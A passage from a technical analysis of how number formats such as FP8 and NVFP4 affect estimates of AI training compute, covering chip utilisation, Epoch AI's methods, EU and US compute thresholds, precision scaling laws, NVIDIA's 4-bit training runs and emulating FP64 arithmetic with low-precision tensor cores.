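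So DeepSeek's chips did no more work per second than Meta's, despite an available peak twice as high. FP8 may still have helped DeepSeek. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of traffic between chips, and the H800's links within a server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, so a BF16 version of the same run might well have been slower. DeepSeek's engineers also describe an overhead specific to FP8 on these chips. Their method gives each small block of numbers its own scale, and Hopper chips such as the H800 have to move partial results from the tensor cores to the general cores to apply those scales. Blackwell's tensor cores apply the scales themselves, so an 8-bit run on newer hardware may get closer to the hardware's peak.

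Two runs are too few to set a rule for FP8 utilisation, and most developers don't publish enough detail to add a third. When the details are public, the two methods usually give similar estimates. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. But mistaking a number format for a neighbouring one changes an estimate by a factor of 2, so the typical gap between the methods is too large to confirm that an analyst has used the peak for the right format.

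The same mistake can distort cost estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) divided each model's training compute by the FLOP a dollar would buy, assuming a constant utilisation of 35%. One of its two methods took FLOP per dollar from Epoch AI's 2022 FP32 trend. For a model trained on tensor cores in FP16, a dollar would have bought several times more operations than that trend implies, so the estimated cost would be too high by the same factor. Epoch AI warned that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller, and it has since replaced the study.

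### How Epoch AI chooses a format

Many published charts of AI training compute rely on Epoch AI's database, so its estimation rules affect a lot of other work. Epoch uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it calculates compute from the model's architecture and training data, or from the hardware if either of those is unknown. It applies no multiplier for precision, so an FP8 operation counts the same as an FP32 one.

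If too little is known about a model to use either method, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. This estimate doesn't depend directly on a number format, although the compute figures for the models used to fit the curve may.

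When Epoch AI estimates training compute from hardware, it takes the number format from the developer's paper or, if the paper doesn't give one, guesses from the date and the kind of developer. Models trained before 2019 typically used FP32. Epoch AI's example of a later model is ImageGPT, an image generator from 2020 whose developer reported about 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a major company had trained the model that year, and calculated 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 TFLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming FP32 on the general cores would have given about an eighth of that.

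The database also labels its estimates by confidence. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, and "Likely" means within a factor of 10. MedBERT, a model for medical records, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that this ambiguity alone adds a factor of 4 uncertainty, enough to move an estimate into the "Likely" group. Confusing FP16 with FP8 changes an estimate by only a factor of 2, which is within the "Confident" range, so readers couldn't detect the error from the label.

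For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI used a language model to search technical reports and code for clues such as "fp16", and identified the training format of 272 out of 837 notable models. The language model was wrong on 8 of the 194 models that staff checked by hand. The larger problem is that the format of the other two thirds, which include many prominent recent models, has to be guessed. The study also found that early adopters of a new format tend to be among the year's largest models, so outsiders have the least information about the models most likely to have switched.

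### What a wrong guess does to the growth trend

Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with an 80% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. The same proportional error in every model's estimate would not change that rate, but an error that begins or ends partway through the period does, as tensor cores changed the price trends.

If every estimate after some date is too high by a constant factor, the fitted yearly slope rises by 6 × f × (1 − f) × ln(factor) / T, where T is the length of the series in years and f is the fraction of that time before the error starts. If the error starts halfway through, this equals the 1.5 × ln(size of the jump) / T used for price trends. The table applies the formula to a seven-year series with true growth of 4.2-fold a year, assuming that the error affects every model in the stated part of the period.

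| Error | Period affected | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2-fold |
| FP8 peak combined with a 16-bit utilisation rate (twice too high) | Last quarter | 4.7-fold |
| 16-bit peak for runs that really got double the speed from FP8 (half the true value) | Last quarter | 3.7-fold |
| FP32 assumed for runs that used FP16 tensor cores (an eighth of the true value) | First quarter | 5.8-fold |

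The first two errors move the growth rate to about the edges of Epoch AI's interval. Their real effect should be smaller, because Epoch AI counts operations from the model rather than the hardware where it can. If only half the recent estimates came from hardware, the first error would raise growth to about 4.4-fold. Confusing general cores with tensor cores causes a much larger error, but it mostly affects models from 2018 and 2019, whose developers published more about them.

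The choice of number format affects the breakdown of the trend into causes more than the trend itself. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips (1.7-fold a year), longer training (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). If analysts rated the chips in the last quarter of the period by their FP8 peaks instead of their 16-bit ones, chip speed would appear to grow almost 1.6-fold a year, well above Epoch AI's interval of 1.36 to 1.48. Measured utilisation would have to fall to compensate, but Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, too few to show reliably whether it did.

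### What the legal thresholds count

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't mention bit widths, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision".

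The European Commission lets providers use either method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. But the hardware formula uses a chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format. In its worked examples, the Commission used 16-bit speeds, 300 TFLOP/s for an A100 and 989 TFLOP/s for an H100, with 50% utilisation. In one example, a language model that took 370,000 H100 hours comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the FP8 peak with the same utilisation would give 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an error far outside the 30% margin.

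US state laws use a higher limit and slightly different wording. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same limit and wording, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because both laws count integer operations, a developer can't avoid the limit by training in INT8 instead of FP8. Neither law adjusts the count for the number of bits.

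Unlike a plain count of operations, the total processing performance (TPP) measure in US export rules multiplies each chip's operations by their bit width. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.5 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 when measured in plain operations. Weighting by bit width, with 16 bits for Llama and 8 for DeepSeek, would raise the ratio to about 23. This figure is somewhat too high, since part of DeepSeek's arithmetic ran in 16 bits.

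Regulators' thresholds use training compute as a rough sign of a model's capabilities, so the argument for counting operations equally in every number format is that capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, makes this argument in its *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues agree, and add that models trained with the same FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in capability. Equal counting is also simple to check, because a regulator who knows the number of parameters and tokens doesn't need to know which layers ran in which format.

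A fixed limit on operations has the drawback of covering cheaper runs as formats get narrower. Suppose a developer trains on Blackwell Ultra GPUs for 90 days at 40% of peak throughput in every format. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 12,900 GPUs in BF16, 6,400 in FP8 and 2,100 in NVFP4. Real runs in the narrower formats would need more GPUs than this, since utilisation falls and engineers keep some layers in 16 bits. Still, a cluster too small to reach the limit in one format may be large enough in the next narrower one. Whether the resulting model deserves the same scrutiny depends on how much a 4-bit operation contributes to its quality.

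### A run near the line

For the example of 3,000 H100s running for 90 days, the 16-bit peak gives 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU limit of 10²⁵, and the 8-bit peak gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over it. If the laboratory trained in FP8 and its chips performed like DeepSeek's, the 8-bit estimate is too high, but whether the run exceeds the limit still depends on which operations are counted. DeepSeek's three counts from the table give 8.0 × 10²⁴, 9.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the last, which includes the unused half of the attention grid, is over the limit.

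The Commission's 30% margin is wide enough to cover all three. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a tighter standard, under which approximations are acceptable only if together they change the total by less than 5%. For DeepSeek-V3, the simple formula's error would be far larger than that. Under the Commission's rule, a reported 9.2 × 10²⁴ could mean a true value of up to 1.2 × 10²⁵. A provider would need an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to be sure of staying under the limit even if the true value were 30% higher.

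The provider can settle the format question with its own records, either by counting FLOP from the model or by multiplying its measured tokens per second by the FLOP per token. Neither method uses the chip's peak performance. The provider then has to decide which operations to include in the total. The Commission and the industry broadly agree on some points, and neither counts the repeat calculations that developers do to save memory. A hardware estimate based on model FLOP utilisation excludes those calculations, but one based on the chips' total arithmetic would include them.

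The Commission counts the computation that produces private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length and then trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. Generation therefore adds 100 × 2 = 200 units and training 10 × 6 = 60, so a provider who applied the usual formula to only the 10 training samples would miss more than three quarters of the computation. Generation may also run in a narrower number format than training, in which case a hardware estimate needs a separate peak and utilisation rate for each.

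If only the chip count and duration are public, an outside analyst's most defensible estimate uses the 16-bit peak and a utilisation rate measured against 16-bit peaks, with an upper bound that assumes the run got the full benefit of FP8. For the 3,000 H100s, the estimate is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the upper bound is 1.8 × 10²⁵. This range includes the EU limit, so the analyst can't tell from the public figures whether the model is covered.

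## How much useful work a low-precision operation does

Counting every operation equally makes sense only if an FP8 or NVFP4 operation improves a model about as much as a BF16 one. To test this, researchers train the same model on the same data in BF16 and in the low-precision format, then compare the final losses, which measure how badly each model predicts the next token. From the difference, they work out how many more operations the low-precision run would need to match the BF16 run's loss. If it would need 25% more, each of its operations is worth 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 of a BF16 operation.

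NVIDIA directly compared how much useful work an operation does in two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. According to *NVFP4* (2025), a summary of the company's research, an MXFP4 run needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that an NVFP4 run reached with 1 trillion. Each token takes the same number of operations in both formats, so an MXFP4 operation did about 74% as much useful work as an NVFP4 operation (1 / 1.36).

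Extending a large run until it catches up is expensive, so analysts usually estimate the extra training with a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of training removes. Researchers fit the constants to experiments.

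### Fewer bits act like fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They trained 465 language models in 3 to 16 bits, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and checked the predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that a low-precision model behaves like a smaller model. Its effective number of parameters is

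N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where P is the number of bits and γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects three parts of the model: the weights, the activations and the data that attention stores about earlier tokens. Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate γ to each and found that the three effects multiply. When all parts use the same format, one average γ is enough. To predict the loss of a low-precision run, they put N_eff in place of N in the scaling law.

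Rounding the weights alone would save no training time, because a GPU needs both inputs to a matrix multiplication in the same format. Kumar and colleagues measured the compute of a run with everything in P bits as C = (6/16) × N × D × P. This is the usual 6 FLOP per parameter (N) per token (D), weighted by bit width relative to 16 bits. US export rules use the same weighting in Total Processing Performance (TPP), so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

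An average γ of 4 reproduces the main results, and the table uses that value.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Share per bit of cost | Model size needed to match 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 5.9% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 86% | 7.1% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 65% | 8.1% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 47% | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 15% | 4.9% | 6.4 |

The best bit width gives the most effective parameters per bit. In the formula, this width is 1.9 × γ, or 7.6 bits here, and Kumar and colleagues put it at 7 to 8 bits for any compute budget. They concluded that 16-bit training wastes bits and that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger.

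Two other findings apply when the bit width or the model size is fixed. If the hardware forces a low bit width, the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a larger model on less data, because low precision leaves the model short of effective parameters. If the model's size is fixed, the best bit width rises with the logarithm of the compute budget, so a developer who trains a small model for a very long time may do better in 16 bits than in 8.

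These experiments were small and rounded only the forward pass, to whole-number formats. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, the optimum stayed near 7 to 8 bits, but the 4-bit models did better than the formula predicted. They also described their cost model as optimistic, because halving the bits usually makes a real system less than twice as fast.

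### A worked example for FP8 and FP4

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters in BF16 and wants the same loss, on the same tokens, from a run in a narrower format. With γ = 4:

1. In BF16 the model has 10 × 0.946 = 9.46 billion effective parameters.
2. In FP8, each parameter counts as 0.646, so the model needs 9.46 / 0.646 = 14.6 billion. The run takes 46% more operations, and an FP8 operation is worth 1 / 1.46 = 0.68 of a BF16 one.
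3. In FP4, each parameter counts as 0.253, so the model needs 37.5 billion. An FP4 operation is worth 0.27.
4. Multiply these values by the chip's speed in each format, relative to BF16.

The next table does the last step for three NVIDIA chips at their dense peaks.

| Chip | FP8 speed relative to BF16 | After the discount | FP4 speed relative to BF16 | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
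| Blackwell Ultra | 2.0 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Rubin | 4.4 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 2.3 |

By this estimate, Blackwell's fourfold speed advantage in FP4 gives almost no benefit for training, and Rubin is more useful in FP8 than in FP4. But the estimate understates how useful FP4 is, because developers now round numbers much more carefully than Kumar and colleagues did in 2024.

### Why more training can make a compressed model worse

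Developers often train in one format and serve the finished model in a narrower one, which means rounding its weights after training. Kumar and colleagues rounded their BF16 models in this way and found that the damage to the loss follows

damage = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

where P is now the bit width of the compressed weights and C, a, b and g are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out close to each other, so the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. It grows exponentially as the bits shrink. The formula explained 97% of the variation in their data.

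More training lowers a model's loss before compression but increases the loss that compression adds. Past some number of tokens, the added loss grows faster than the original loss falls, so further training makes the compressed model worse. Training operations past that point have negative value if the developer plans to serve the model in few enough bits. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training packs more information into the weights over time, so rounding them destroys more.

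Models trained in low precision degrade less when served in low precision, because their weights have already adapted to rounding. In the formula, the degradation is zero when the training and serving formats match.

Recent commercial models show little damage from low precision, though they are a weak test. NVIDIA compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-parameter model of 2026, to NVFP4 after training, leaving some layers in other formats. It reports that the compressed version matches the BF16 version on nearly every benchmark. For one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the BF16 and NVFP4 versions both solved 52.2% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. The NVFP4 version scored lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work (22.1% against 24.4% for BF16), and higher on GDPval, a test of office work (19.1% against 17.2%). Because the differences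 go in both directions, they look more like noise than a steady loss.

Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 36 per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 2,000 per parameter, a ratio at which the formula predicts far more damage. NVIDIA also used NVFP4 for Nemotron's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, which should have protected the model.

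### QuEST moves the optimum towards 4 bits

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the best trade-off at about 4 bits for both weights and activations. The researchers trained models of up to 800 million parameters on up to 80 billion tokens, using whole-number formats of 1 to 8 bits and two improvements to the rounding.

Their forward pass first multiplies the weights and activations by a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s that mixes each value with its neighbours. This spreads out unusually large values, so a few of them no longer stretch the scale for the rest. The software then picks the scale that minimises the average rounding error. In the backward pass, it ignores the corrections for values that rounding moved a long way, since those corrections are the least reliable. The resulting gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as gradients computed without rounding,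 even deep inside the model.

QuEST asks which bit width gives the best accuracy for a given model size in memory, assuming that training compute is not the limit, which is a different question from the one a compute estimate needs answered. In the same memory, a 4-bit model can have four times as many parameters as a 16-bit one. Panferov and colleagues also trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter, so the 4-bit model saw four times as much text, and its training took 16 times as many operations.

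The backward pass also ran in 16 bits, so about two thirds of the training arithmetic gained no speed from 4-bit circuits. The extra training may be worthwhile for a company that serves a model to millions of users, but the result doesn't show how much useful work a 4-bit training operation does.

QuEST shows that γ depends on both the rounding method and the bit width. If better rounding moved the optimum in Kumar and colleagues' formula to 4 bits, γ would be about 2.1. An FP8 operation would then be worth 0.94 of a BF16 operation, and an FP4 operation 0.62. On Blackwell Ultra, the FP4 speed-up after the discount would rise from 1.6-fold to 3.7-fold.

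### Forward and backward rounding

Using a single discount per format also assumes that the discount stays the same as training runs grow. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits*, tested this assumption mathematically for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Ordinary rounding to FP4 always turns 5.3 into 6, while stochastic rounding gives 6 with 65% probability and 4 with 35% probability, which averages to 5.3. Each rounded number is less accurate on average, but the errors cancel over many steps instead of accumulating in one direction.

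Wang and Mahoney proved upper and lower bounds on the error of a simplified two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, with weights averaged over the whole training run. Rounding only in the forward pass doesn't change the rate at which error falls with compute, so it raises the compute needed to reach a given error by at most a constant factor. Rounding in the backward pass does change that rate, and each operation can then do less useful work as the run gets larger.

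If the gradients are in 4 bits, a discount measured on a small run may be too favourable for a large one. The theory also supports the basic case for low precision, which is that at a fixed budget, coarser rounding improves the model whenever the savings allow enough extra size or training time to outweigh the added error.

The proof covers a linear model that rounds only two quantities, which is far simpler than a real network, but Wang and Mahoney also ran tests on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. When they analyzed the final weights instead of the averaged ones, forward rounding caused more of the error. Engineers already treat the two passes differently, and large runs now provide some direct evidence.

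### Nemotron 3 Ultra and its 0.4% gap

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest training run the company knows of that used 4-bit arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes. The model uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula.

The run used NVFP4 for the matrix multiplications in most layers, with stochastic rounding for the gradients and a random Hadamard mixing step. Several parts stayed in wider formats:

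- the final 16 of the 108 layers
- the attention layers' projections, the multiplications that prepare their inputs and outputs
- the output step of the Mamba layers, which replace most of the attention layers and carry a running summary of the text
- the projections that shrink data before the parallel expert blocks and expand it afterwards
- the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, and the extra layers that predict several tokens ahead

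NVIDIA reports an average loss gap to BF16 of less than 0.4%. To measure it, NVIDIA took the model saved at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched everything to BF16, trained for another 74 billion tokens and compared the loss with that of the main run. This avoided training a second copy of the model in BF16, which would have doubled the cost.

| Starting point | Gap over the first 5 billion BF16 tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion |
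|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

From the first two starting points, the gap was still growing when the test ended, so a model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have done better than these branches. The 0.03% in the last row is less encouraging than it seems, because training became unstable in that period and the loss of both versions rose in the same way, which pushed the difference towards zero. Switching to BF16 didn't fix the instability, so the 4-bit arithmetic wasn't what kept it going.

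The gap after switching was nearly the same at all three starting points. If rounding in the backward pass made 4-bit operations steadily less useful as training continued, the gap should have widened between 5 and 16 trillion tokens. But the branches were short and all started from weights already trained in NVFP4, so they could miss a slow loss of quality.

### What a small loss gap costs

A gap of 0.4% corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. The calculation below is for Nemotron 3 Ultra's active parameters and uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69).

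1. The parameter term is 406.4 / (55 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.091, and the data term is 410.7 / (20 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.077. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of 1.858.
2. A gap of 0.4% is 0.0074.
3. More compute can reduce only the first two terms, which add up to 0.168. The gap is 4.4% of that.
4. Both terms fall slowly. Raising parameters and tokens together until the loss is 0.0074 lower takes 1.34 times as much compute.

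The 4-bit operations in this run therefore did about 1 / 1.34 = 0.75 times as much useful work as the same number of BF16 operations. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller models from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, which compares them with full BF16 versions. The gaps in the table are upper limits.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss gap to BF16 | Extra compute to close it | Value of an operation |
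|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 0.4% | 34% | 0.75 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 0.81% | 30% | 0.77 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2% | 59% | 0.63 |

All three values are far above the 0.27 that Kumar and colleagues' formula gives with γ = 4, and close to the 0.62 it gives with γ = 2.1. Part of the improvement comes from keeping about 15% of the layers in BF16, so the values describe a whole mixed-precision run. The rest probably comes from finer scaling and better rounding.

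The constants are the weakest part of the calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to ordinary transformers, but the three NVIDIA models replace most attention layers with Mamba layers. When Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the fit, they got different constants, which put the extra compute for Nemotron 3 Ultra closer to 50%. A low-precision operation would then do about two thirds as much useful work as a higher-precision one.

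The loss gap may also exaggerate the practical difference. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a test in which NVIDIA switched an earlier model from NVFP4 to an 8-bit format at 19 trillion tokens and continued training to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but none of the benchmark scores showed a sustained gain, so NVIDIA kept the version trained entirely with its NVFP4 recipe. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model from 2025 scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when trained in NVFP4 and 62.62% when trained in FP8. However, benchmarks are too noisy to detect a loss gap of a few tenths of a percent, and the gap should still matter to a developer who would pay for a third more compute to lower the loss slightly.

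At peak speeds, doing 85% of the arithmetic in NVFP4 and the rest in BF16 would make the run 2.8 times as fast as an all-BF16 run on Blackwell, and 3.4 times as fast on Blackwell Ultra. If an average operation in the mixed run does only 0.75 times as much useful work as one in the all-BF16 run, the speedups fall to about 2.1 times and 2.6 times.

### Short tests mislead

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* compared several 4-bit recipes and found that their ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. An 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in NVFP4 trained smoothly for 300 billion tokens and then broke down. With the last 15% of its layers in BF16, the same recipe ran to a trillion tokens.

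The longest runs behind Kumar and colleagues' formula used 26 billion tokens, and the longest in QuEST used 80 billion, so neither set of runs could have shown this kind of late failure.

Recipes are still improving, however. Compared with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the best combination tested, called Mosaic, reduced the loss gap by 0.36 percentage points on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano and by 0.24 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest single gain came from a more accurate way of keeping gradient errors unbiased, together with a better choice of scales. By the same calculation, the older recipe's gap of about 1.17% on Nemotron 3 Nano would take about 46% more compute to close, compared with 30% for Mosaic. So software changes alone raised the value of an FP4 operation from about 0.68 to 0.77.

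### An 8% speed-up from chips rated three times as fast

Real runs also fall short of the rated speeds. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* (November 2026) describes training Inkling 2 Small on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which are rated three times as fast in NVFP4 as in MXFP8, an 8-bit format with shared scales. The model has 594 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

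The company ran the forward pass of the expert layers in NVFP4 and the backward pass in MXFP8, with stochastic rounding. Its engineers reasoned that random errors in the backward pass average out over the many tokens in a batch, but errors in a consistent direction build up over layers and training steps. Wang and Mahoney's theory also gives reasons to be careful with the backward pass.

The mixture made pre-training 8% faster than running everything in MXFP8. The forward pass is only a third of the arithmetic, so running all of it three times as fast, with nothing else changed, would have made the run 29% faster (1/9 + 2/3 = 0.78 of the original time). The real gain was smaller because only the expert layers used NVFP4, and because the faster arithmetic left the GPUs waiting for data from one another. The company therefore also had to round the data sent between GPUs.

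Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the good ones, became 20% faster. Generating text uses only the forward pass, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so smaller weights also help with generation.

An analyst who combined the 4-bit peak with a utilisation rate from 8-bit training would therefore overstate this run's compute almost threefold.

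### How quickly developers change format

An estimate of a recent training run's compute also depends on how likely its developer was to use FP8 or FP4. Epoch AI's study of 272 notable models found that developers took three to four years to adopt earlier formats widely. FP16 and BF16 each had some users in their first two years, reached half of new models in about the third year and became the default within five. From this pattern, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that FP8 could be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later.

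The 2026 runs suggest this timeline is too slow for the largest developers. By November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab was using full 8-bit training as the baseline for its improvements, and NVIDIA had already pre-trained two large models in NVFP4, about two years after the first chips that support it. This matches the early stage of the earlier cycles Epoch AI described, but with FP4 instead of FP8. If 4-bit training keeps to the same schedule, starting from NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model in 2025, about half of new models would use it in 2028, the year Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard. In that case, FP8 might be the default only briefly, or never.

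But this evidence comes from two companies, and one of them sells the chips. The projection covers all notable models, and many developers still use older GPUs with no FP4 support, so FP8 by 2028 remains plausible for that wider group.

Mixed-precision runs also make the question harder to answer. Epoch AI labels a mixed-precision model by its narrower format, reasoning that most of the operations run in it. That worked for mixtures of FP16 and FP32, but in Inkling 2 Small the 4-bit forward pass is at most a third of the pre-training arithmetic, so the label "FP4" would be wrong for most of the operations.

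### Rebuilding 64-bit arithmetic from 4-bit products

In training, how many low-precision operations it takes to replace one high-precision operation depends on how much rounding error the model can tolerate. Scientific software often tolerates almost none, which allows a more exact comparison. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) describes a method for computing FP64 matrix products on a Blackwell Ultra B300 using only its 4-bit tensor cores. The method ran up to 83 times as fast as NVIDIA's standard FP64 routine on the same chip.

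The method, a version of the Ozaki scheme, relies on remainders. Multiplying 7 by 8 using only small numbers, for example, starts with finding the remainders of both after division by 3, 5 and 7.

| | Divided by 3 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Remainder of 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Product of the remainders | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Its own remainder | 2 | 1 | 0 |

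Of the whole numbers from 0 to 104, only 56 leaves remainders of 2, 1 and 0 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. The software uses the same principle for matrices. It converts the FP64 numbers into integers of up to 53 bits, computes a separate low-precision matrix product for each divisor's remainders, and combines the results.

Matrices with 16,384 rows and columns need divisors whose product exceeds 2¹²¹, so the method must use many small divisors. FP4 can't represent every small integer. Doubling its values gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 and their negatives. Because 5 is missing, the software writes it as −8 + 13 × 1 and stores −8 and 1 in separate matrices. A divisor that needs two such matrices takes three or four products instead of one. The whole calculation takes 59 FP4 products, down from 75 in the earlier *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026). Mazumder and colleagues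 proved that no scheme of this type can use fewer than 59 with divisors from a wide range that they specify. In FP8, their method takes 30 products, compared with 42 before.

These counts give a third estimate of what an FP64 operation is worth, alongside bit width and the number of adders in a multiplier.

| Low-precision format | Operations per FP64 operation, by bit width | In the ETH Zurich method | By adder count |
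|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 30 | 176 |
| FP4 | 16 | 59 | 702 |

Weighting operations by bit width, as TPP does, undervalues FP64 almost fourfold for this job, and weighting them by adder count overvalues it. A better algorithm can also lower the ETH Zurich figures, as the drop from 75 to 59 shows. A plain FLOP count would be 59 times higher for the FP4 version, even though both versions do the same job.

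The exchange rate also reduces FP4's speed advantage. The earlier FP4 study used a workstation GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, with a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 and a measured 1.85 TFLOP/s in FP64, a ratio of about 1,080. Dividing by the exchange rate of 59 leaves an advantage of at most 18-fold for FP64 matrix products.

The factor of 83 on the B300 is large partly because the chip's own FP64 circuits are slow. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that NVIDIA cut their speed about 30-fold from the previous chip, the B200. The B200 reaches 40 TFLOP/s on FP64 matrix products, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), so the B300's own circuits should reach about 1.3 TFLOP/s. Multiplying by 83 gives about 110 TFLOP/s, less than three times the B200's speed. The B200 can use low-precision products too, and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* concludes that the B300 only matches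 the B200's best speed by using them.

GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's own software for the same conversion recorded the best time on the B300 for matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, at 108 milliseconds. The choice of low-precision format also depends on the chip. The INT8 version needs only 16 products, but it ran at least 3.1 times slower than NVIDIA's software because the B300 is slow at INT8.

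The method also loses accuracy because it scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second to its largest value, so very small values in the same row or column lose some of their digits before the multiplication starts. Mazumder and colleagues checked the error over the whole output matrix, which can hide a larger error in a single entry. According to GeekRadar, protecting values up to 65,536 times smaller than the largest takes 78 products instead of 59, and protecting a range of 2⁶⁴ takes 134.

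The gain is also specific to large matrix products, in which the arithmetic grows much faster than the work of preparing data. Matsuoka estimated that low-precision circuits would speed up the three-dimensional Fourier transform, another common step in scientific simulations, by at most 1.3 to 1.9 times on the B300. On Rubin, whose FP64 circuits are faster, using low-precision circuits instead would make the transform 8 to 11 times slower.

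## Splitting a jump in performance into its causes

A chip's rated speed can rise because engineers built faster circuits, because the numbers got narrower, or because the maker began counting operations that the chip skips. Most jumps between generations have several of these causes. An analyst can separate them by writing the jump as a product of factors, one for each cause, and comparing the factors' logarithms.

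For example, NVIDIA's headline speeds are 20 PFLOP/s for Blackwell and 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin, both in sparse NVFP4, so Rubin looks 2.5 times as fast.

1. Measure each cause as a ratio, changing one thing at a time. In dense BF16, Rubin is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 times as fast. Moving from BF16 to dense NVFP4 multiplies Rubin's speed by 8.75 and Blackwell's by 4, which adds a factor of 8.75 / 4 = 2.19. Counting sparse operations multiplies Rubin's dense speed by 1.43 and Blackwell's by 2, a factor of 0.71.
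2. Check that the factors multiply to the total: 1.6 × 2.19 × 0.71 = 2.5.
3. Take the natural logarithm of each factor, which turns the product into a sum. Dividing each logarithm by that of the total gives the cause's share.
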